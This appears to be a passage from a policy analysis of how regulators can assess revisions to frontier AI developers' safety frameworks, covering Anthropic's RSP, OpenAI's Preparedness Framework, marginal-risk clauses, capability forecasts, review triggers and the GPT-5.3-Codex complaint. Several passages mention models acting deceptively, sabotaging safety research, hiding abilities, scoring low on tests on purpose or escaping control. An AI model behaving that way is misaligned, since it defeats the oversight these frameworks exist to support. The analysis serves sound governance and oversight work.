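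In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

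Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This may be the most likely situation, with several companies at a similar level and at least one of them less careful. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises don't cover. The promises would also be hard to enforce, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits that it will often have too little information to tell whether the promises apply.

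Anthropic argues that it faces a collective action problem: if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite adds that the old policy had led readers to believe Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The employee also felt that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work.

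*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that the rewrite did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. Anthropic did give up a promise about future ones. For instance, RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the combined risk from all its released models, states whether the benefits justify that risk, and lists noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't reach it.

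A regulator can check the Roadmap against Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Because the archive keeps the original wording, a reader can see whether the company met the goal it first set or an easier one.

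Risk Reports and Roadmaps make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't limit the company the way the old pause commitment did. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could publicly report that its models pose a high risk and still train the next one.

Anthropic's smaller revisions strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report. But it also reduced who must see the full text from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. This matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves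 out too much.

### The separate compliance frameworks

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses further legal requirements in separate documents, chiefly its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has changed its legal commitments by comparing versions of the policy.

Anthropic's policy and its compliance framework can't be interchangeable. Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, manipulation, or radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Code requires tiers for all of these. Anthropic therefore has to set those tiers elsewhere. If it deleted the manipulation tier from its compliance framework, no redline of the policy would show the change.

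OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In May, it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and says the older document includes practices beyond what the law requires.

A developer could therefore weaken either its voluntary framework or its compliance framework without changing the other. California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A developer with both could argue that only the compliance framework counts. Regulators should ask each developer which promises it considers binding, and keep a version history of both documents.

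The Code also limits how far Anthropic can rely on Version 3.0's new pause condition in the EU. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks from its model acceptable, whether or not it leads its competitors. Anthropic might still argue that a risk is acceptable because others already pose it, which is why marginal-risk clauses matter to the AI Office.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. The two rules are more similar than they sound, because OpenAI's 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas High in the 2025 version describes what a model can do without them. A model with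 dangerous abilities and strong safeguards could pass under either version. A regulator has to check that both versions define their risk levels the same way before deciding which is stricter.

The treatment of manipulation changed more clearly. OpenAI removed it from its framework, which ended the framework's pre-release test for it, and said it would rely on its terms of service, limits on the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI still needs tiers for manipulation, so the AI Office should look for them in the company's compliance framework.

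In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it made the changes to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most, strengthen the requirements for reducing them, and clarify how it tests models and makes decisions. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* that it set a high bar for "severe harm" so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A sharper focus is a fair reason for a shorter list of risks. To justify leaving out manipulation in particular, OpenAI would also need evidence that the danger is smaller than it had thought, or that rules for users control it as well as testing did.

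eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another revision of its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its work on stronger safeguards to an incident involving its own systems and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It described better monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Regulators can check whether the new version adds a level above Critical, which the Code will require once a model reaches Critical, and whether it commits OpenAI to those training safeguards. OpenAI can later drop a safeguard described only in a blog post without changing its framework.

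In June 2026, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, as measured by the MASK benchmark. The limit was so lenient that removing it may have made little difference to safety. But the change weakened accountability by leaving outsiders with less to enforce, since anyone with the benchmark could have checked whether xAI was meeting the limit.

### Measuring risk against competitors

Fortune reported that the marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework would let the company consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

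Anthropic's conditions are mostly procedural. If the company considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must use its Risk Report to describe the competing models, explain how much the comparison mattered, set out the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also admit when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

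The argument that one developer's restraint achieves nothing is strongest for misuse. Suppose ten groups a year want an AI model's help with a weapon, and a competitor sells an equally capable model with no safeguards. All ten can use the competitor's model, so the careful developer's refusals prevent very little.

This argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. Suppose two developers each run a 1% yearly risk that their own AI systems escape control and cause a disaster. The combined risk is about 2%, and if one developer pauses, it falls to 1% even if the other carries on. A clause that treats both kinds of danger alike therefore allows too much.

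The main objection is that standards will fall together. Stelling and colleagues raise this danger because several developers measure their risk against competitors. If each company may accept 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on sale, the accepted risk could more than double after eight such releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards be more protective than a competitor's would prevent this if every company adopted and followed it, but each company judges for itself how its safeguards compare.

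Developers avoid this problem in some thresholds by using a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and for its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A marginal-risk clause can undo that protection. A model may cross the threshold because it is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, but then be exempt from the safeguards because competitors' models are just as helpful.

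*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that when recruits tell a rival company they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, the rival becomes much more interested in adopting it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down. If he is right about how practices spread, one company's restraint does some good even when others don't follow at once, which somewhat weakens the collective action argument.

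The AI Office can also demand safeguards from every company that sells such models in the EU, which no single developer can do to its competitors. Anthropic thinks outside bodies that govern all the relevant developers could best put its industry-wide recommendations into effect. The company's argument for a conditional promise is therefore also an argument for a regulator to hold everyone to the same standard.

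The AI Office met the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 and published its report of the meeting on 3 August. According to Digital Magazin, a German technology site, the Office told the signatories that marginal-risk clauses are allowed only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. A developer can't simply point to a competitor. Digital Magazin takes this to mean that the developer must document which model it is comparing its own with and which checks it will still do, and that the Office may reject the evidence. The Office had not settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is more dangerous.

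One clear exception would be a model whose weights anyone can download. No regulator can recall it, so another developer's safeguards may add little protection against the dangers it already creates. By the same logic, METR's example framework requires robust protection of a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as some model already free to download, since a thief would gain nothing from stealing a weaker one. A competitor's model on sale in the EU should not count, because the AI Office can act against it instead.

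### Telling a correction from a loosening

A change to a framework is a correction if it helps the developer keep to the level of risk it had already accepted, and a loosening if it raises that level. The same edit can be either, depending on the evidence behind it. Suppose the invented developer raises its threshold on the virology questions from 70% to 85%. This is a correction if a large trial has shown that models scoring 80% give novices no real help. It is a loosening if the only new evidence is that the developer's next model scored 74%.

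A regulator can test a revision in four steps.

1. Apply both versions to the models and test results that the developer already has. If the new version never requires less than the old one, the developer hasn't loosened the rule for those cases.
2. If it does require less, look for new evidence about the danger, the safeguards or the test. The evidence should be good enough to justify the change even if the developer had no model near the threshold.
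3. Find out what the developer has added in exchange, and whether it limits risk or only requires more reporting.
4. Compare the date of the change with the dates on which the developer learned how its next model was performing.

The test would work better if developers stated how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues note that an explicit risk tolerance gives outsiders a fixed point for seeing when standards weaken. Without one, the regulator has to infer from the old rules how much risk the developer used to accept.

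Several past changes show how the test works.

| Change | Does it require less? | Reason or evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: the time limit between full tests goes from three months to six | Yes | Frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests | Probably a correction, if the tests improved |
| Anthropic, May 2025: the ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Yes | Few employees could steal a model, and the feared misuse involves many users | Uncertain until Anthropic shows how many employees could do it |
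| Anthropic, February 2026: the pause depends on competitors | Yes | Pausing alone might make the world less safe | A loosening, with an openly stated reason |
| OpenAI, April 2025: manipulation leaves the framework | Yes | A sharper focus on the most important risks | A loosening, unless rules for users work as well as tests |

The 2024 change shows why a regulator should look at when a developer changes a rule as well as the reasons given. Anthropic had just finished its latest evaluations three days late when it lengthened the interval allowed between them. But it disclosed the delay, explained that the extra days had improved the tests, and kept a separate trigger based on how much more computing and research had gone into a model. If later evaluations were more thorough, the longer interval probably did no harm. A regulator could check this by comparing test records from before and after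 the change.

When assessing the insider change in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the regulator should ignore Anthropic's label of "minor revision". The change amended a footnote that specified which thieves the company had to defend its models against, and it excluded a class of insiders. Anthropic's reasoning concerns the threat itself, which is the right kind of reason, but the conclusion depends on a number that outsiders can't see.

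When a regulator finds that a developer has loosened its framework, the developer may still have had good reason to do so. Anthropic, for example, may be right that a pause by one company would do more harm than good. The regulator should then discuss whether the higher risk is justified, rather than let the change be described as a mere update.

### A revision the test cannot decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changed the threshold for automated AI research. The company had been asked to settle a difficult case in which AI makes research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

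Suppose, using invented figures, that training normally becomes nine times more effective each year. Easy improvements then run out, and the yearly gain would drop to three times without AI, but AI's help keeps it at nine. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because the same gain would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than it used to be. A reader of an earlier version might have thought that this crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best earlier rate, which would mean a yearly gain of 81 times.

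Anthropic's reason is good. It designed the threshold to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and a steady overall rate gives less reason to expect that. The new wording also made the threshold harder to cross, at a time when the company's models were getting close to it.

Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that its models had not reached the threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked at the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had now met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging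 Indicators*, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

If the July models had crossed the threshold even under the new wording, the revision made no difference, and Anthropic's mistake was in how it applied the rule. If they had crossed it only under a broader reading of the old wording, the revision spared the company some duties. A Risk Report with significant redactions must go to an outside reviewer if it covers a model above the threshold, and the promises to delay also depend on the threshold. The practical loss may have been small, since Anthropic invited METR to review its work anyway.

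The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Rodriguez, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Even that range, which is for a date three months later, includes values well below and well above a doubling.

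The AI Office could ask for the unredacted data, the discussions that led to the July wording, and any estimates staff had made by then of the July models' effect on research. If those estimates showed that the models crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the office would have grounds to suspect that the change had loosened the threshold. It still might not be able to prove this, because nobody observed how fast research would have gone without AI. Two honest experts with all the records could therefore disagree about whether the models had crossed the old threshold.

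## Whether a framework will stay adequate: forecasts and review intervals

A framework can fit every model a developer sells today and still fail within a year, because the developer will be selling different models by then. The EU Code requires developers to estimate when their models will pass the next tier and to reassess the framework every year, or sooner if something important changes. A regulator has to judge whether the estimate is honest and whether a year is too long to wait.

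### The estimate each developer must give

For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. Samwald and colleagues let developers give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, but require them to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer might estimate a 10% chance of passing the next cyber tier within six months, 30% within a year and 70% within two years.

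The estimate affects what the developer has to do now, because its yearly assessment must consider how it expects to build and sell models over the next 12 months. A developer that sees a 30% chance of passing a tier in that time can't reasonably put off preparing the safeguards for it, though one that sees a 2% chance probably can. Developers therefore have a reason to give late dates, and the Code sets no specific penalty for a bad estimate.

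The AI Office can compare the estimate with the developer's other statements about its plans. Each model report must describe the techniques the developer intends to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ in ability. The office can also use statements to investors, such as Anthropic's November filing, which took into account models that the company expected to build. If a developer told investors to expect automated research within 18 months but told the AI Office that the matching tier was five years away, it would have to explain the difference.

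The Code also lets developers draw on forecasts they make together. The AI Office and the Code's signatories meet in a taskforce, and at its March 2026 meeting the Office planned to pool such estimates across developers. Pooling would cancel out some individual errors, and a company might name an early date more readily if its competitors did the same. But a developer that expected to pass a tier next month could conceal this by citing the group's median estimate of two years. To prevent this, the AI Office would need to collect each company's own estimate before showing anyone the pooled one.

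The plan seems to have produced little in public, though the AI Office may be collecting estimates privately. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the July meeting and doesn't mention pooled estimates. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the AI Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a stocktaking of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November. A stocktaking could be the starting point for a forecast, but it doesn't predict when a given developer will pass its next tier. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that the panel was still scoping its initial work on 23 November.

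### How far abilities grow between reviews

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between two reviews by a factor of

2^(time between reviews ÷ doubling time).

The best-known doubling times are for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. AISI gives 4.2 months, but for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

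| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4.1 times | 17 times | about 290 times |

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a developer whose best model can do two-hour tasks at one yearly review will have a model that can do 16-hour tasks at the next. Between the two reviews, its models would cross a threshold set at tasks that take a full working day.

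Researchers disagree about these figures partly because the results depend on the starting date they use. The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut delays the date at which a model is forecast to reach a given horizon by less than six weeks, whereas a wrong doubling time can put the forecast off by years.

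The rate of growth may also change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, allows for each doubling to take less time than the last. It also uses a different measure, the amount by which AI speeds up coding, because its authors are less uncertain about what value would correspond to automated coding. METR's October estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier also suggests that doubling times may be getting shorter. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, growth over a year would rise from 8-fold to 64-fold.

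The bigger problem for regulators is that METR's tasks mostly involve software. Nobody has shown that a model's ability to help with a biological weapon doubles at the same rate, and the trial with novices showed that excellent exam scores don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. Developers should therefore estimate a separate growth rate for each risk, and say so when they have too few measurements to do this.

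### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI went from its first launch treated as High for cyberattacks to its first model at Critical in 208 days, well within one yearly review cycle. The High launch was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began giving customers access two days later.

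A 12-month deadline counted from the February launch would not have required a new assessment until February 2027, five months after Astra reached its first customers. The Code's grounds for an early assessment applied by August, because by then OpenAI had evidence about Astra's abilities and had reported an incident involving its own systems. The case is a strong argument against relying only on a yearly deadline, but not against the Code's approach, which combines a deadline with events that trigger an earlier assessment.

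The seven months partly reflect OpenAI's decisions, because the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. The actual time from High to Critical was shorter if that model was slightly below High, and longer if an earlier model had already reached High unnoticed.

As a signatory with a model at High, OpenAI had to estimate when it would have a model above that level. The AI Office can now compare that estimate with what happened. If OpenAI thought Critical was years away, the AI Office should ask what OpenAI got wrong and whether it made the same mistake in its estimates for biological weapons or loss of control.

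### How forecasts have fared

Experts outside the companies have tended to expect slower progress than AI has made. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize.

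Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) attributes the claimed result to an unreleased model. An early success wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, since 60% by 2040 includes the possibility of success in 2026. But the institute itself concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

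In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could reach a dangerous cyber tier long before that, so a developer can't use these dates to justify a late estimate for its own tiers.

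A median also hides how much forecasts vary. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the AI Office collected only one date from each developer, it would miss each developer's own uncertainty.

The wording of a question matters too. The institute first reported that experts gave a slow-progress scenario a 28% chance. A reader commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, that the experts had estimated the chance that this scenario would match reality better than two others. The institute agreed to correct the report. A developer could make the same mistake by estimating when a model will "resemble" a tier instead of when it will meet the tier's definition.

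Forecasters who expect very fast AI progress have overestimated its speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid automation. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 13 to 17 months.

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, shows how quickly such forecasts can change. OpenAI announced o3, a strong model, while the survey was open, and people who answered afterward generally expected more progress. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, respondents expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance in 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) found in May that OpenAI's o4-mini had already passed the median human expert, though not the best one, on the five tasks with results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*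 describes the respondents as fairly junior people who expected advanced AI soon, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. But a developer's staff may react to news in the same way, so the AI Office should ask when an estimate was made and request a new one after any large advance.

Outsiders forecasting biological risk often don't know how close today's models are to a threshold. *AI and Biological Risk*, one person's attempt to predict when models will cross such thresholds, found it unclear whether Anthropic considered its measured uplift close to its CBRN-3 threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested two OpenAI models but published little to help readers interpret the results. The AI Office receives unredacted model reports and can demand the data behind them, so it should be able to forecast better than outsiders.

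It will still be hard to prove that a developer's forecasts are biased. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a single surprise is weak evidence of bias. Suppose developers gave a 20% chance to passing each of ten tiers within a year, and passed five. If the estimates were right and the outcomes were independent, five or more would happen only about 3% of the time. But one powerful model can pass several tiers at once, which would make the evidence weaker, so the AI Office would need several years of forecasts.

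It doesn't have to wait that long to use them sensibly. Preparing safeguards too early wastes some money, but preparing them too late leaves the developer with a dangerous model that lacks adequate protection. Developers should therefore plan around the date by which there is a 10% chance of passing the tier, rather than the median date. In the example above, this would mean having safeguards ready in six months, even though the developer thinks passing the tier will more likely than not take over a year.

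### What should set off a review

A developer can review its framework on a fixed date, after a particular event, or when its training compute or test scores pass a set level.

| What starts the review | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Slow changes, and problems that nobody had noticed | Anything between two dates | Hold the review just before testing a strong new model |
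| An event, such as a new ability, an incident or a weakened safeguard | Sudden changes, including problems at other companies | Changes that nobody looks for or reports | Avoid tests that might reveal a change, or call it immaterial |
| A rise in training compute | Large new models, before training ends | Gains from better methods, better tools or more computing per answer | Stop just below the limit, or leave some of the computing out of the count |
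| A test score | Measured progress towards a threshold | Abilities outside the test, and progress beyond its hardest tasks | Test the model badly, or train it to score lower |

The Code's 12-month deadline for a review runs from when the developer places "the model" on the market, but the text doesn't specify what happens when a developer has several models. If every launch restarted the 12 months, a company that released a model every four months would never have to do a yearly review. The AI Office should read the rule as setting a separate deadline for each model, since the Code calls for signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose.

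Event triggers depend on what a developer knows, so a developer that tests less has fewer grounds for an early assessment. The Code limits this problem by requiring developers to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators free access to them. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The AI Office can therefore learn of some events and ask why the developer hasn't reassessed its framework.

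At the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office explained how developers could analyse how a model is actually used as part of this monitoring. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes this as a move from a snapshot to continuous observation. Usage data could show, for instance, that customers had connected a model to new tools and were getting it to do things it had failed to do in tests. Developers must also use their best efforts to gather information that helps them estimate when they will pass the next tier, and a rapid rise in what customers achieve with a model would be relevant to that estimate.

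A compute trigger applies earlier than the others, but it is easy to avoid. Suppose a developer must review its framework whenever it trains a model with four times as much compute as the last one. If it uses 3.9 times as much, and its methods have become three times as efficient, the new model has had the equivalent of nearly 12 times as much compute, but the developer does not have to review its framework. A better trigger would also count efficiency gains, though the regulator would then have to trust or check the developer's estimate of them.

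The Code requires lighter tests between full assessments, but it doesn't specify what result should lead to a new assessment of the whole framework. A developer could specify this in advance, for example by promising to reassess its framework within 30 days if a light test shows that a model has covered half the remaining distance to the next tier. A developer would find it hard to avoid reassessment if this rule were combined with a yearly date and the Code's event triggers, because it would have to game all of them at once.

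### How large the safety margin has to be

The part of the Code's safety margin that covers later gains in ability has a size that a developer can calculate. It follows from how fast the ability grows and how long the developer will wait before checking again. The developer also needs time to put safeguards in place once it finds that it needs them. It should therefore act at

trigger level = threshold ÷ 2^((review interval + time to add safeguards) ÷ doubling time).

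Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and new safeguards take two months.

| Time between reviews | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 16.9 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 23.4 hours | 16.8 hours |

With yearly reviews and a four-month doubling time, the developer would have to start adding safeguards when its best model reached 3.5 hours, less than a tenth of the threshold. With reviews every three months, it could wait until 16.8 hours. A regulator could let developers choose between testing more often and acting earlier.

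The developer also has to allow for measurement error. METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 2 hours 42 minutes, which is below the 3.5-hour trigger for yearly reviews. But the upper end of the interval is 5 hours 50 minutes, which is above the trigger, so a careful developer would act. With six-monthly reviews, the trigger would be 10 hours and the developer could safely wait.

The formula doesn't work directly for exam scores, because a score of 70% can't double. The hypothetical developer could instead use the odds of a correct answer, which are 70 to 30 at its threshold on the virology questions. If those odds doubled every four months, it would have to act at 23% with yearly reviews and at 45% with six-monthly ones, even before allowing time to add safeguards. Both figures are far below 64%, the score at which it would have to act to allow for weak elicitation alone. The doubling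 assumption is also hypothetical, and a real developer would have to check it against its own models' past scores.

Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. A doubling time describes average progress, but a single new model might gain as much as the trend predicts for a year. If the margin is smaller than the largest jump developers have seen between two successive models, they should increase it to match that jump.

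### The cost of changing commitments too often

Developers object that constant revision makes commitments unstable. Staff and outside evaluators can't prepare for a test if its threshold may change before they run it, and customers can't rely on a promise that may last only three months. Each revision gives the company a chance to loosen a rule just as a new model approaches it. Frequent deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months.

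This is a good argument against rewriting frameworks every few months, but a much weaker one against checking them that often, because a developer can review a threshold and leave it alone. It can also replace the tests it uses to measure risk without changing the level of risk it accepts, much as a government can update the basket of goods behind its price index without changing its inflation target. If the developer commits in advance to a rule for replacing tests, such as adopting a harder one once two successive models score above 90%, changing the test fulfills that commitment.

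Regulators could also make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. A developer could tighten a threshold at any time, but could loosen one only at a scheduled review, and not while it had an unreleased model near that threshold. This would make it harder for a company to use frequent reviews as an excuse to loosen its thresholds. A developer would sometimes have to keep a threshold that new evidence had shown to be too strict, but only for a few months.

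The Code itself can also become outdated. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in two years, so the AI Office may need to use its power to issue guidance between reviews. It also has to consider how many companies would accept stricter terms, because a signatory can withdraw at any time.

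## What regulators have done since frameworks gained legal force

By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly fined a developer over its safety framework, ordered changes to a framework or found one inadequate. The AI Office had sent developers two rounds of questions. California had sued OpenAI, but under laws much older than the state's framework act. These cases still show how a developer defends its own wording and how little a regulator can learn from a company that answers slowly.

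### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having High cyber risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with this level of risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

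OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI explained this in the safety report released with the model. It added that its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

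The dispute is partly about what the framework says. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that depended on it. A company may reasonably clarify a sentence that readers have misunderstood, but a developer that can do so on the day of a release can resolve every doubt about its framework in its own favour. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, and the attorney general could argue that adding a condition is a change even if the developer calls it a clarification.

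The rest of the dispute is about whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it has no definitive way to assess this and relies on tests of related abilities. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the new one lacked autonomy. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, but didn't do the same for autonomy, although it admitted that its autonomy tests were incomplete. A developer shouldn't be able to drop a safeguard on the grounds that its model lacks an ability nobody can measure properly.

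The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no SB 53 case over the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had called the act's requirements very low, since a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it. Even these requirements are hard to enforce if the company also interprets its own plan.

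### Missing ratings in OpenAI's second framework

The Midas Project made further allegations in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which cites Fortune. They concern the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document of May. It commits OpenAI to giving each new model a level from one to three for each of the four risks that the EU Code specifies, including loss of control. The level determines which safeguards the model needs. The Midas Project found no such levels in the safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

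OpenAI said it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level in the older framework, and readers can guess the matching level in the newer one. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control separately, so OpenAI has no older rating for that risk to replace the missing one.

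OpenAI may have rated the models without publishing the ratings, or it may never have rated them. The attorney general could find out by requesting each rating and its date. If the ratings predate the releases, the dispute is only about what OpenAI had to publish. If OpenAI never rated the models, it broke a rule it had written that spring.

The penalty would depend on how a court counted the violations. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each one, so OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if the court counted the three releases, or up to $12 million if it counted the 12 missing ratings (four risks for each of three models).

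### What the July incidents showed about frameworks

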